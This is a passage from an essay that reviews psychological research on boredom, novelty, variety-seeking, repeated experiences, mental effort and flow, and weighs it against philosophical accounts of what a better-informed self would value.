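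But Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014), in *Is thinking really aversive?*, went back to the data and pointed out that 57% of these people never shocked themselves and only 17% did so more than twice. People also found the shock only mildly unpleasant, rating it 4.12 on a scale from 1 to 9 where 5 was neutral. Those who shocked themselves had enjoyed their thoughts about as much as those who did not.

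The participants' own explanations are the strongest evidence against the original interpretation. Of the 18 who shocked themselves, 14 gave some kind of curiosity about the shock as a reason, and only four mentioned boredom. People can be wrong about their own motives, and the participants had all felt the shock already, so they had little left to be curious about. But the study had no comparison group with both a button and something interesting to do, so it can't show how many people would have pressed the button even if they weren't bored.

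Later experiments better separate boredom from curiosity. Danckert and Elpidorou report that other researchers made some people bored and others sad, and that the bored people shocked themselves more often. Both groups had the same button to be curious about, so boredom itself seems to have made a difference, unless sadness makes people less curious. But how often people accept a mild shock is weak evidence of how much they would give up to escape boredom in ordinary life.

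If Fox and colleagues are right that the motive was curiosity, the original study supports the case for removing boredom. A curious person might press the button even if she could not feel bored, so removing boredom would not necessarily stop people from trying things.

### Choosing cockroaches

The psychologists Bench and Lench (2013) argued in *On the Function of Boredom* that boredom motivates people to take up a new goal when the old one no longer benefits them. They think it does this by making people want to feel something different once an emotional reaction has faded. They published three experiments on the idea in 2019. Dolan (2025) describes the experiments in *Boredom drives people to seek new experiences*, with comments from Bench.

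In the first experiment, 55 students repeatedly looked at dull pictures of things like leaves and light bulbs. They could then see more of the same or switch to unpleasant pictures, including cockroaches and dirty dishes. More than half chose the unpleasant ones, and students who were more bored were more likely to do so. But the unpleasant pictures were also the only new ones, so this experiment can't show whether the students wanted anything beyond a change.

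The second experiment fixed this problem. It randomly divided 150 people into a group that watched repeated pictures for about 12 minutes and a group that saw them briefly or not at all. Everyone then chose between new unpleasant pictures and new neutral ones. The bored group chose the unpleasant pictures more often and reported a stronger wish for something new, and this wish statistically explained part of the difference between the two groups' choices.

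In the third experiment, 145 people got bored of either pleasant or unpleasant pictures and then chose among four new sets. Dolan reports that over 70% chose a set unlike the one they had been watching, but three of the four sets were different, so people choosing at random would have done so 75% of the time. The direction of their choices is better evidence. People bored by pleasant pictures often chose more unpleasant ones, and people bored by unpleasant pictures tended to choose more pleasant ones.

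The experiments don't support the general conclusion that the drive for novelty outweighs the desire for comfort, although Texas A&M University's press release about them, *Feeling bored?* (2025), says they suggest this. Looking at a photograph of dirty dishes hardly makes anyone less comfortable, and each person made only one choice. The experiments also did not test whether the new pictures made anyone less bored.

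They are weak support for Yudkowsky too, since his kind of novelty has to teach a person something. Bench told Dolan that by "novel" he and Lench mean emotionally different, not necessarily new. A student who switches from light bulbs to cockroaches learns about as little as before. If boredom mainly drives people towards a different feeling, alternating between two stale pleasures might prevent it quite well.

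### Monsters and their favourite foods

Better evidence about learning comes from an online game. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) asked 382 people to guess which of two foods various cartoon monsters liked. The monsters came in four families. In the easiest, the answer depended on a single visible feature, so a monster with a big flame might like fries and one with a small flame might like salad. The second family added an irrelevant feature. In the third, the answer depended on a combination of two features. In the fourth, the answer was random, so nobody could learn it.

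After 15 compulsory guesses for each family, everyone made 250 more, choosing a family each time. One group could choose freely. The other was told to learn as much as possible about all four families for a test. Everyone received one dollar regardless of how well they did. The table shows how the two groups divided their guesses.

| Family | Free choice | Instructed to learn |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 33% | 21% |
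| One feature and a distraction | 21% | 19% |
| Two features combined | 22% | 23% |
| Random | 23% | 37% |

People with no instructions tended to choose the easiest family, which fits Hanson's suspicion that many people are happy to keep winning in the same way. But 52 of these 186 people mastered all three learnable families without being asked to or earning anything extra, so at least some people will choose to learn when learning is the only visible reward.

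Ten and colleagues then asked what best predicted each choice. They scored the appeal of a family as

U = a × PC + b × LP

where PC is the proportion of correct answers in the person's last 15 guesses for that family, and LP, or learning progress, is how much that proportion changed from the earlier part of those guesses to the later part. Suppose someone gets 4 of the first 7 right and 7 of the next 8. Her accuracy has gone from about 57% to 88%, so LP is about 0.3. For a family she has mastered, it is zero. For the random family, it stays close to zero apart from luck. The weights a and b differ from person to person.

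The formula with both terms fitted the choices of more than 70% of people better than either term alone. This shows that progress affected what people chose, but not that they generally preferred more of it. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average weight on progress was only about 0.08 in the free group, and the weights varied so widely that many people must have had negative ones, meaning that fast progress with a family made it less appealing to them.

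People who followed progress learned more. Of those who based their choices mainly on it, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly chose whatever they got wrong most often. The second group wasted many guesses on the random monsters. A person who seeks only difficulty can therefore get stuck on an impossible task, and paying attention to progress helps her leave it.

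Poli, Meyer and colleagues, in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, also found that people stayed longer where they were learning faster and chose where to go next partly by how much progress they expected. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, found that 102 four-year-olds playing a touchscreen game about hiding characters preferred activities that were newer to them and offered more progress. In both studies, novelty attracted people separately from learning progress.

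Researchers still disagree about how to measure learning progress. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue that a learner should respond to the size of a change in performance, regardless of its direction. By their measure, a sudden run of mistakes can attract a learner as strongly as a sudden run of successes. That would make sense if the task had changed, since there would be something new to learn, but they say new experiments are needed to distinguish the possible interpretations. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (2026) also links curiosity to the expectation of learning, and reports that expecting a task to take more effort did not affect people's curiosity.

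These studies are about curiosity, and they apply to boredom only if Danckert and Elpidorou are right that people get bored when their errors stop shrinking. If they are right, the case for a painless substitute is stronger, because engineers already use learning progress to choose what a machine-learning system should practise next, and the calculation works whether or not the system feels anything. However, nobody has shown that a human brain could rely on such a measure alone.

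### When people are bored too often

People who are often bored do badly, which seems odd if boredom is useful. Besides the links with depression and gambling, van Tilburg and colleagues list unsafe driving, poor sleep, worse school results and, among adolescents, binge drinking. They also cite a study in which people who were frequently bored were more likely to die of heart disease.

In *The Good of Boredom*, Elpidorou treats proneness to boredom as a malfunction. He thinks boredom can fail to move a person on, or can move her to something exciting that doesn't matter to her, so the boredom soon returns. This would explain why reckless driving doesn't cure people who are often bored.

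The problem may also lie outside the person. Van Tilburg and colleagues mention the suggestion that someone stuck in an extremely boring job will score as boredom-prone because she is bored so often. In that case, her boredom would be working properly, and the remedy would be a different job.

All these links are correlations, and the questionnaires may partly measure something other than boredom. Van Tilburg and colleagues describe research in which scores on the standard scales had more to do with seeing one's whole life as boring than with how often or how intensely a person felt bored. Depressed people may well see their lives that way, in which case depression would explain their scores, rather than boredom explaining their depression. So the evidence is a good reason to help people who are bored all the time, but not to remove everyone's capacity for boredom.

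### A life without the warning

Elpidorou thinks that removing boredom from everybody would be a mistake, and he compares it to pain. He argues that just as people with congenital analgesia injure themselves without noticing, people who could never be bored would not notice when a situation was unsatisfying or monotonous, and would do nothing to get out of it.

The comparison with pain is persuasive about the danger of being unable to feel bored, but the two cases differ. Doctors have examined people who can't feel pain, whereas Elpidorou cites nobody who can't feel bored, so his account of their lives is a prediction. Pain also usually shows where the damage is, while boredom gives much vaguer guidance. Elpidorou says that bored people often want to do something else without knowing what. They may flick through television channels and stay as bored as before.

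People also have other reasons to leave a dull situation. A woman might abandon a stale hobby because a friend invites her sailing, or because she can see that she has stopped improving. Elpidorou expects the objection that knowledge could replace boredom as a motive, and he answers that this underestimates how strongly boredom motivates people. He cites the shock-button study, which supports him less than he supposes if most people who pressed the button did so out of curiosity. But he is probably right that for many people, knowing their job is pointless isn't enough to make them leave it.

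He also makes an exception for boredom that does harm. A student who finds an important class boring may stop listening, when she would do better to look for a new way to approach the material. A better signal might take account of how much she will need the class next year, whereas her boredom responds mainly to how the class is going now.

None of this makes boredom good in itself, and Elpidorou explicitly denies that it is. He values it because it helps people to grow and to build lives they find meaningful. He also thinks a good life needs more than happiness. Someone who agrees with him could still accept Pearce's substitute, provided that it prompted people to change what they were doing as reliably as boredom does and left them with the same projects to turn to.

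### What a function leaves open

An account of what boredom does can explain why people have it, but it would explain this equally well if engagement had no value beyond the food and skills it brought their ancestors. Hunger, for example, gets people to eat, and if a pill supplied everything the body needs, someone who didn't care for meals would lose nothing by taking it and feeling no hunger. Loneliness may have evolved in much the same way, because people were safer in groups. Yet a person who was perfectly safe alone, and who took a drug that stopped her feeling lonely, would still seem to lack something if she had no friends. Both feelings have a function, but the cases differ because of what people think of meals and friends, and boredom could be like either hunger or loneliness.

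Danckert and Elpidorou start from the premise that mental engagement with the world feels good. A hedonist can accept this and say that only the good feeling matters, so an engineer might as well supply it directly. Someone who values engagement itself can say it feels good because people recognise that it is worth having. Both would expect the same results from the monster game.

A more telling experiment would test people who could not get bored and who felt equally content with every family of monsters. If they still left the easy families to work out the rule that combined two features, they would not be doing it to escape boredom or feel better. That would show that they wanted to learn, but whether they were right to want this is a question about values.

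## Whether people judge repetition and effort correctly

Some people prefer novelty because they expect to enjoy it more, and experiments can test that prediction without settling what has value. Suppose a woman goes somewhere new every summer because she expects that a second visit to the same island would be dull. If she would enjoy the island more than the new place, she is making a mistake by her own standard and should go back. But if she wants to see new places whether or not she enjoys them more, learning this gives her no reason to change her plans. The same applies to someone who chooses or avoids hard tasks because of how he expects them to feel.

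### Three snacks in three weeks

Simonson (1990), in *The Effect of Purchase Quantity and Timing on Variety-Seeking Behavior*, compared people who chose several items in advance with people who chose each item just before consuming it. In one experiment, everyone got a snack on each of three days. Of those who chose all three in advance, 64% picked three different snacks, compared with 9% of those who chose day by day.

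*Diversification Bias* (Read and Loewenstein, 1995) repeated the experiment with 378 students whose classes met once a week. Each student had one snack a week for three weeks, from a choice of six. Those who chose all three in advance averaged 2.27 different snacks, while those who chose week by week averaged 1.61.

Of the 84 students who had chosen in advance and gave complete answers, 37 said at least once in the later weeks that they would now prefer a different snack, and 31 of those 37 wanted less variety than they had planned. This is stronger evidence than the counts alone suggest, because random changes would mostly have increased variety. However, the students couldn't actually swap snacks, so changing their minds had no consequences.

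Students whom Read and Loewenstein let taste every snack before choosing in advance picked just as much variety as those who hadn't, so uncertainty about what they would like doesn't seem to explain the mixture. Students who knew they would get samples of everything straight after choosing also picked about as much, so a wish to learn about the other snacks doesn't seem to explain it either, though both would be sensible reasons to choose a mixture. Reminding students who chose week by week what they had last time made almost no difference, which suggests that they weren't choosing less variety because they forgot.

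Read and Loewenstein think people instead plan as if the snacks were closer together in time than they are. This could mislead someone. Suppose a student gets 10 units of pleasure from Snickers, 8 from peanuts and 7 from tortilla chips. Each extra Snickers in an afternoon gives her 4 fewer units than the one before, but after a week she enjoys it as much as ever.

| Plan | All in one afternoon | One a week |
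|---|---|---|
| Snickers, Snickers, Snickers | 18 | 30 |
| Snickers, peanuts, Snickers | 24 | 28 |
| Snickers, peanuts, tortilla chips | 25 | 25 |

The most varied plan is best for one afternoon but worst for three weeks, so she loses 5 units if she plans the three weeks as if they were an afternoon.

The order of the students' snacks supports this explanation. Among those who chose two of one kind and one of another, 65% of the advance choosers put the odd one in the middle, as if they needed a rest from their favourite, compared with 28% of those who chose week by week. In a later experiment with imaginary snacks, Read and Loewenstein drew attention to the length of the gap by asking people to plan for three days and then for three weeks. Their average variety score fell from 2.32 to 1.90. People who planned for the weeks first scored 2.17. With real snacks, the same reminder produced a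 difference in the expected direction, but it was small enough to be due to chance.

Kahneman and Snell measured enjoyment directly in an experiment that Read and Loewenstein describe. People ate yogurt while listening to the same piece of music every day for a week. They predicted that they would like both much less by the end, but they liked the yogurt more on the seventh day than on the first, and their liking for the music fell less than they expected.

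### Choosing the set or choosing the item

People also seem to choose more variety simply because they are choosing several things together. On Halloween in 1993, Read and Loewenstein offered children Milky Way and Three Musketeers bars at two neighbouring houses. All 13 children who took two bars from one house took one of each. Of the 25 who took one bar from each house, only 12 ended up with two different bars. Less than a minute separated their choices, so they had no time to tire of a bar, and a mistaken forecast about tiring of one is unlikely to explain the difference.

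It isn't clear that the 13 children made a mistake. Twelve out of 25 is about what one would expect if the children at separate houses liked the two bars equally and picked at random. The 13 may also have liked the bars equally and used variety to break the tie, in which case they lost nothing by choosing one of each.

A defender of variety could also say that the children who chose two bars together were the ones who saw what they were choosing. Brentano thought that a pair of different goods can be worth more than a pair of similar ones, and nobody can take that into account while looking at one item at a time. On this view, a woman may understand her interests better when she plans a year of opera, hiking and a language course than when she sits down one evening to watch the same series again. Read and Loewenstein similarly grant that planning several choices together can protect people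 from momentary desires, and that a varied diet is good for them. But they call the students' choices biased because they see no comparable reason to eat three different snacks.

So the experiments give us reason to doubt people's choices when they pick variety because they expect to tire of their favourite. This doubt applies much less to a considered wish for a varied life, which may not involve any prediction about enjoyment.

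### Songs that people like less

People sometimes switch away from a favourite even when they choose one item at a time. In *Choosing Less-Preferred Experiences for the Sake of Variety*, Ratner, Kahn and Kahneman (1999) found that people did this even when they would have enjoyed repeating the favourite more. People looked back more fondly on varied sequences, although they had enjoyed them less at the time. Another possible explanation was that a weaker song makes the favourite sound better afterwards, but the experiments showed no sign of this.

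*Which Is Better* (Read, Antonides and colleagues, 2001) similarly had people choose two audio tracks to hear one after the other. People liked sets with little variety most, but they were more likely to pick a varied set when they chose both tracks together. This is better evidence of a mistake than the snack study because it measured how much people liked what they got, not just whether they changed their minds.

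Other researchers dispute how much enjoyment people lose by switching. In one of Ratner and colleagues' experiments, people made 20 choices from a set of three or six songs. Brown and Feinberg (2004), in *A Variety of Effects*, reanalysed the data and found that variety contributed more to enjoyment than the original analysis had suggested. They agree that people remember varied sequences more fondly, but think this may be partly because people had enjoyed the variety at the time. If so, some of the people who switched judged their own enjoyment better than Ratner and colleagues supposed.

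Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein (2011), in *Is variety the spice of life?*, argue that whether variety improves an experience depends on how quickly people consume it. They describe another of Ratner and colleagues' experiments, in which people heard a favourite song 15 times and enjoyed it less after the sixth. Someone who hears the song once a month might never tire of it. This supports Fischer's point about spacing out repeatable pleasures, at least over the short periods that psychologists can study.

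Even a hedonist has to count the pleasure of remembering a sequence of songs as well as the pleasure of hearing it. Suppose a man gets 8 units of pleasure from each of 20 plays of his favourite song, but an average of 7 from each of 20 varied songs. Choosing variety gives him 20 fewer units during the evening. If he later remembers the varied evening fondly 50 times, and each memory gives him half a unit more than a memory of the repetitive evening would, he gains 25 units. Whether he chose badly therefore depends on how often he thinks about the evening later, which experimenters seldom measure.

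### Going round the museum again

In *Enjoy It Again*, O'Brien (2019) ran seven studies, with 3,356 people in total, comparing people's predictions about repeating an experience with what happened when they repeated it. One study took place outside a genetics exhibit at a Chicago science museum, where visitors could watch chicks in an incubator and learn about cloning. Researchers asked some visitors to rate their visit and predict how much they would enjoy going round again immediately. They sent others round again and then asked them to rate the second visit. The first group expected the repeat to be duller, but the second group enjoyed it about as much as their first visit.

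O'Brien found the same kind of error with a film and a video game. Enjoyment sometimes fell the second time, but by less than people predicted. In another study, described in Chicago Booth's *Time May Be the Best Treatment for Jealousy*, people watched a virtual walking tour of a city, and 92% then chose to see a different city rather than watch the same tour again. Most were willing to give up some of their payment to avoid the repeat, and the average amount was 12%. O'Brien reports that in the studies where people paid to avoid repetition, they would have enjoyed the repeat at least as much as the new alternative.

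The offer to pay may have suggested to people that the repeat was worth avoiding. Chicago Booth argues that the offer should then also have changed the minds of the few who had chosen to watch the same tour again, and it didn't. But only 8% of people made that choice, and they were probably the least worried about repetition, so the fact that they stuck with it is weak evidence about everyone else.

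O'Brien's explanation is that people imagine a second visit by replaying what they remember, which leaves out everything they missed. When they go back, they notice new details. The error was larger for more complex experiences, and the novelty people found the second time partly explained it.

If he is right, the findings weaken the case for preferring variety but strengthen the case for preferring novelty in the stricter sense, since visitors enjoyed going back partly because they could still learn from the exhibit. Yudkowsky could accept all these results and say that people often look for new things in the wrong place. The studies give Peer much less support, because a table leg soon has no new details left to discover.

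They also don't show that people are wrong to expect boredom in a very long life. Each visit to a museum leaves less to discover, so people who underestimate how much they will enjoy the second visit may still be right about the fiftieth. O'Brien accepts in *Bored?* (2026), a review of this research, that enjoyment typically declines when people repeat something many times. He also told a reporter that the novel option is better in many cases (*You're more likely to enjoy something the second time around, study finds*, The Citizen).

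Two later experiments in the review suggest what affects the decline. In one, people spent $5 a day for five days, either buying themselves the same small treat each day or giving the money away in the same way, for instance by putting it in a café's tip jar. The givers' happiness faded more slowly, although their spending was just as repetitive. In the other, people ate popcorn with chopsticks or with their hands. Those using chopsticks enjoyed it more in the first round of tasting, but not in the second.

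The popcorn result suggests that changing how people do a stale activity may not keep it fresh. The giving result is more promising, because it suggests that people can keep enjoying a repeated activity if it matters to them. But the giving test lasted only five days, and the givers also had the satisfaction of knowing they were being generous.

### People who would choose an interesting life

The studies so far measure whether variety makes people happier, but some people may want an interesting life even if it doesn't make them happier. In *A psychologically rich life*, the psychologists Oishi and Westgate (2022) describe such a life as having a variety of interesting experiences that change a person's perspective. They distinguish it from a happy life, which is comfortable and pleasant, and from a meaningful life, which has purpose. Scientific American's *In Defense of the Psychologically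 Rich Life* gives an example of one in Goldmund, a penniless wanderer in a novel by Hermann Hesse.

In a 2020 study, Oishi and his colleagues asked people in nine countries which of the three lives they would choose if they could have only one. Scientific American reports the lowest and highest shares.

| Life chosen | Lowest share in any country | Highest share in any country |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 49.7% | 69.9% |
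| Meaningful | 14.2% | 38.5% |
| Psychologically rich | 6.7% (Singapore) | 16.8% (Germany) |

The psychologically rich life had some supporters in every country but was never close to being the most popular. This partly supports Hanson's suspicion that Yudkowsky is describing a minority taste. But a forced choice shows only what people put first, and those who chose another life may still care a great deal about psychological richness. People who chose the happy life may also have assumed that it would contain plenty of variety.

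Oishi and his colleagues also asked less directly, by having people think of their greatest regret and say how their lives would have been different without it. About 28% of Americans and 35% of Koreans said their lives would have been psychologically richer. One person regretted not going to a four-year college and missing "some interesting experiences". These figures are higher, but they depend on people's ability to imagine a life they never had. Visitors couldn't predict how they would feel about an exhibit they had just walked through, so people's guesses about a different life may also be wrong.

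*The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life* (Oishi and Cha, 2026) examined which emotions best distinguished happy, meaningful and psychologically rich lives. In a study of 435 people, a psychologically rich life was associated with thrill, compassion and grief, while a happy life was associated with happiness, satisfaction and little regret. Another study, of 158 people, also linked a rich life with grief. Someone who knows this and still wants a rich life isn't making the kind of mistake O'Brien describes, because she isn't predicting that it will be more pleasant.

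It is uncertain how many of the people who chose the rich life understood it this way. A description of surprising and interesting experiences is easy to like, and few people picture the grief. In *Psychological Richness*, the psychologist Kashdan says he thinks psychologists were too quick to accept the rich life as a third path to a good life, although he has spent his career studying curiosity and wanted the idea to succeed. People may also learn to want what they have. *Beyond pleasurable and meaningful* reports that people in seven of the nine countries rated their own lives above the midpoint for psychological richness. Singapore, where the fewest people chose such a life, was one of the two exceptions.

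A better test would be to describe a typical week of each life, including the bad days, and then let people choose. This would show what people want when they have a more accurate picture, though the answer might still differ between countries. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* argues that aiming for as much happiness as possible may be mostly a priority of Western, educated and rich societies. If so, someone who gives up some enjoyment for an interesting life has not necessarily miscalculated.

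### Why people choose work that feels bad

People seem to know that effort is unpleasant, but they sometimes choose it anyway. David, Vassena and Bijleveld (2024), in *The Unpleasantness of Thinking*, combined 170 studies in which 4,670 people did 358 tasks. The more mental effort a task took, the more people reported feelings such as frustration, irritation and stress. This link appeared in very different groups of people and kinds of task, though it was weaker in Asia than in Europe or North America.

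The finding undermines the idea that people choose hard thinking because it feels good in itself. Bijleveld suggests that chess players put up with the effort because they have learned it leads to something rewarding. But the result doesn't show that effort alone causes the bad feelings. People tend to work hardest at tasks that are going badly, so some of those feelings may come from frustration at failing. An average across hundreds of tasks can also hide a few that people find both hard and delightful, which are the ones defenders of challenge most want to keep.

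Whether people avoid effort also depends on the alternative. Wu, Ferguson and Inzlicht's *Do Humans Prefer Cognitive Effort Over Doing Nothing?* reports 12 studies in which people repeatedly chose between a mental task, such as adding numbers, and something that took no effort, such as doing nothing or watching a computer do the task. People chose the mental task more often than they would have if they simply disliked effort, and in some versions they often preferred it.

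This fits what psychologists know about boredom, because doing nothing can be unpleasant too. It is therefore only weak evidence that people value effort for its own sake. Someone who does sums to escape an empty screen might stop if she could read a magazine instead or could no longer feel bored.

*Rewarding Cognitive Effort Increases the Intrinsic Value of Mental Labor* (Clay and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence that people can come to want effort itself. In the first experiment, 121 people did a memory task. For some, the reward depended on how much effort they made, which the researchers estimated from heart activity. Everyone then chose the difficulty of a set of maths problems, knowing there would be no more rewards. Those who had earned rewards for effort chose harder problems than the others. Five online experiments with 1,457 people supported the result.

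These people knew the payments had stopped, so they were not wrongly expecting to be paid. Like the miser's love of money in Mill's example, a taste for effort can begin as a means to a reward and outlast it, at least for a short time. The experiments also show that someone else can easily create such a taste, so people may wonder whether their own love of difficulty came from teachers and employers who found it useful.

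Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018), in *The Effort Paradox*, propose that effort is both costly and valued. People avoid it when they can get the same thing more easily, but they also value some things more because of the effort involved, and choose some activities because they are hard. Their proposal can be put as a sum:

worth of an activity = value of the result − cost of the effort + value added by the effort

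Suppose the view from a summit is worth 10 to a climber. If she walks up, the discomfort subtracts 4 but doing it the hard way adds 6, so the walk is worth 12 and the cable car only 10. If a drug removed the discomfort and changed nothing else, the walk would be worth 16. But she may value the walk partly because it hurts, in which case removing the discomfort would also remove some of the 6. The proposal doesn't settle which would happen, and that matters a good deal to anyone who wants to keep challenge but remove the strain.

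The value that effort adds may also rest on a mistake. In experiments by Norton, Mochon and Ariely, published as *The IKEA Effect* (2012), people who folded their own origami valued it almost as highly as work by experts, and wrongly expected other people to agree. A man who is proud of a wobbly bookcase because he thinks it is well made should be less proud once he learns that it wobbles, but if he already knows that and is proud of having built it, he has nothing to correct. The 2025 experiments by Campbell, Wang and Inzlicht found that exerting effort increases meaning, but they leave the same question open, because people might find a task more meaningful to avoid feeling that they had wasted their time on it.

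None of the main studies of effort compares people's forecasts with outcomes the way O'Brien's do. The effort studies show that hard thinking usually feels bad and that people sometimes choose it, but they don't show whether those people expected it to feel better than it did. The case for correcting the preference for effort is therefore weaker than the case for correcting the preference for variety.

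### Absorption without a matched challenge

People often defend challenge by saying that it absorbs them. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi called this absorption flow. According to a popular account, people enter flow when a task's difficulty matches their skill. A tennis player would be bored playing a beginner, anxious playing a champion, and absorbed playing an equal. If the account is right, people who want to be absorbed need challenges.

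Melnikoff, Carlson and Stillman (2022), in *A Computational Theory of the Subjective Experience of Flow*, argue that flow depends on something else, namely how closely the outcomes people want are tied to what they do. They measure this with mutual information, which is the amount that learning one thing tells someone about another. Suppose a woman throws darts and hits the target half the time. In one game, every hit wins a prize and every miss loses. Knowing whether she hit then tells her everything about whether she won, and the mutual information is 1 bit. In another game, a hit wins 60% of the time and a miss wins 40% of the time. The mutual information is then

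1 − H(0.6) ≈ 0.03 bits

where H(0.6) is the uncertainty that remains about the prize once she knows whether she hit. The target is equally difficult in both games, but the theory predicts that she will be much more absorbed in the first.

Melnikoff and colleagues tested the theory in five experiments and found that people reported more flow, enjoyed the activity more and paid closer attention when the mutual information was higher. The match between difficulty and skill did not explain the results.

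Difficulty still matters in the theory. If the dart player improves until she hits 95% of the time, the mutual information in the first game falls from 1 bit to about 0.29, because she nearly always wins and learns little from each throw. In a game with only two outcomes, the theory therefore agrees with the popular account that an easy target will absorb an expert less. The two accounts differ more over activities with many possible outcomes, such as playing with clay, where small hand movements can produce many different results and nobody is trying to beat anything.

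If Melnikoff and colleagues are right, absorption is a poor reason to insist on challenge. A designer could absorb people by making their actions matter, without making those actions difficult. A climber who values difficulty itself could agree, since her view doesn't depend on climbing being the only way to become absorbed.

### What ratings of enjoyment leave out

All these studies would be easier to interpret if only enjoyment were valuable for its own sake. A visitor who rated both trips round the exhibit 6 out of 7 would then have had two equally good experiences. But if she also values understanding, the second trip could have been better, because she finally grasped how cloning works, or worse, because she saw the chicks again and learned nothing new. Her ratings can't show which, because the scale measures only enjoyment.

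Even a perfect record of everything a person felt during her life would not settle whether discovery is worth some frustration, because people who agreed about every entry could still disagree about that. Using the record to conclude that she should have repeated her favourite song assumes the first step of the hedonist's argument.

Ratings can show that someone failed to get what she wanted if researchers know what that was. O'Brien says that people in his studies paid to avoid repetition because they wanted to enjoy themselves more. They got no extra enjoyment, so they failed by their own standard. That conclusion doesn't extend to a traveller who visits a new city because she wants to know what it is like.

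Researchers could separate the two motives by correcting people's forecasts before they choose. They could tell viewers of the city tour that people like them enjoyed a repeat as much as a new city, check that the viewers believed it, and then offer the same choice. If the share who wanted a new city fell from 92% to about half, most of the original preference was probably a mistake about enjoyment. If it stayed near 92% and people still gave up money for a new city, they would seem to want something that the enjoyment ratings didn't measure.

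## What reflection would do to these preferences

A viewer may know she would enjoy the city tour she has already seen just as much as a new one, and still give up money to see a new city. She has corrected her forecast of her enjoyment but kept her preference. She could reflect further by asking whether that preference fits with her others, and whether she would keep it if she could choose.

### A hundred films and a hundred lives

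Because of boredom, someone who pays to see a good film once would not pay a hundred times as much to see it a hundred times. Most people would also not pay a hundred times as much to save a hundred strangers as to save one, a pattern psychologists call scope insensitivity. In *Boredom vs. Scope Insensitivity* (2009), Wei Dai points out that Yudkowsky wants people to protect boredom and correct scope insensitivity, and asks what justifies the difference.

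Yudkowsky sometimes describes scope insensitivity as bad arithmetic, as if the brain could not multiply by eight. Wei Dai doubts this, because brains multiply by eight easily in other contexts and the effect begins with numbers as small as two. He thinks scope insensitivity is more likely an adaptation, like boredom. If he is right, we can't justify respecting boredom more than scope insensitivity on the grounds that boredom evolved.

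Wei Dai separates what people feel from what they choose. Saving two lives doesn't feel twice as good as saving one, but a donor can still choose the charity that saves more people. Yudkowsky advises her to do so with the slogan "shut up and multiply". Nobody advises a bored filmgoer to disregard her feelings in this way. Wei Dai's explanation is that people value watching a film only for the good feelings it gives them, whereas at least some people value strangers' lives apart from the pleasure of saving them.

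This explains why nobody should sit through the hundredth screening, but it doesn't support Yudkowsky's view of novelty. If a film is worth only the pleasure it gives, an edit that restored the pleasure would make the hundredth screening as good as the first. To object to that edit, Yudkowsky has to say the filmgoer also wanted something else from the film, such as to learn from it.

Several readers thought the comparison was unfair because it matched seeing the same film repeatedly with rescuing a different stranger each time. A closer parallel would be rescuing the same man a hundred times, and one reader said he would start to wonder why the man kept needing rescue.

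Another reader argued that the two cases could differ even if people valued films and lives in the same way. Suppose that n viewings of a film are worth √n. The first viewing adds 1, but the hundredth adds only about 0.05. Suppose also that having N people alive is worth √N. With 8 billion people alive, saving one adds about 0.0000056, and saving a hundred adds almost exactly a hundred times as much. This is because the curve is steep near zero, where the film viewings begin, and nearly straight at 8 billion. A donor who counts only the people she has saved herself also begins at zero, so her hundredth rescue would mean little to her, but she would then care more about her own record than about the strangers.

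### The boredoms people regret

Wei Dai notes that people already feel bad about some of their boredoms. A music lover is sorry that his favourite piece no longer moves him as it first did, and a wife wishes she were still as deeply in love with her husband as she used to be. Dai thinks both might well remove these boredoms if they could. Each has lost a feeling for something they still think deserves it, and few people would think that of a film they have seen a hundred times.

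But Wei Dai warns that people who removed only some of their boredoms might end up doing the one thing that no longer bored them, over and over. Suppose the music lover gets 12 units of pleasure from his favourite piece when it is fresh and 10 from anything else. If each hearing in a row lowers his pleasure in the piece by 4 units, he moves on after one. If an edit reduces that drop to 1 unit, he can listen three times before anything else is better. If it reduces the drop to zero, he never has a reason to stop, even though everything else can still bore him.

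Wei Dai guesses that careful reflection would lead people to "reduce some of our boredoms, but not eliminate them completely". He expects a similar compromise about strangers. People would become more empathetic, but they would not value lives in strict proportion to their number, because then they might sacrifice everything else they cared about. The music lover example gives some support to the guess about boredom, but it assumes that he wants to keep hearing other things. Someone who didn't would have no reason to stop at 1.

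One reader suggested judging whether a feeling points to something valuable by seeing if it survives clearer thinking. The same reader admitted that boredom might be a bad example, since nobody wants to feel unlimited boredom with no way out.

### What a better-informed self would want

Some philosophers use a similar test to define what is good for a person. On these theories of idealized preferences, it is roughly what she would want if she were fully informed. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, explains that the theories are attractive partly because they make a person's good depend on something in herself, so she has no reason to feel alienated from it.

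The American philosopher Richard Brandt proposed in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) that a desire is rational if it survives "cognitive psychotherapy", his term for picturing the relevant facts vividly and repeatedly. A man who refuses to return to an island because he expects to be bored could go over the evidence about second visits until his reluctance faded. His lack of interest in carving a thousandth table leg would probably survive, because no fact counts against it, and so would Peer's love of carving, for the same reason.

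Mill feared that analysis was wearing away his feelings. If his love of a good cause had disappeared when he thought about the facts, Brandt would have to call it irrational under his test. Mill could object that the analysis had damaged him.

In 1986, the American philosopher Peter Railton proposed that a person should ask what a fully informed version of herself would want her actual, less informed self to want. Separating the two selves is useful for thinking about novelty, because nothing would be new to the fully informed one. She might have no interest in a detective novel whose plot she already knew, but could still advise her actual self to enjoy the surprise. She might also advise her actual self to keep the feeling of boredom until a machine could signal when an activity had nothing more to offer.

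David Lewis says in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) that something is a value if people would want to want it once they had imagined it as fully as they could. The music lover already wants to want his favourite piece, so Lewis's theory supports an edit that revives his love of it. A woman judging Peer's life would have to imagine decades of contented carving from the inside. If she still didn't want to want that life, it would not be a value for her. Peer could imagine her life just as fully and prefer his own.

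### An adviser who has seen everything

This assumes that someone could know what many different lives are like and compare them fairly. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal as a "birds-eye point of view" on all one's possible lives and doubts that it can do what these theories require. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the approach "unworkable". *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of Sobel's paper by the blogger Gwern, sets out his argument as a series of options, outlined below.

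1. The adviser hasn't lived the lives she is judging. She may then lack information that only experience can provide.
2. She has lived them one after another and remembers them all. The earlier lives then change what the later ones are like for her.
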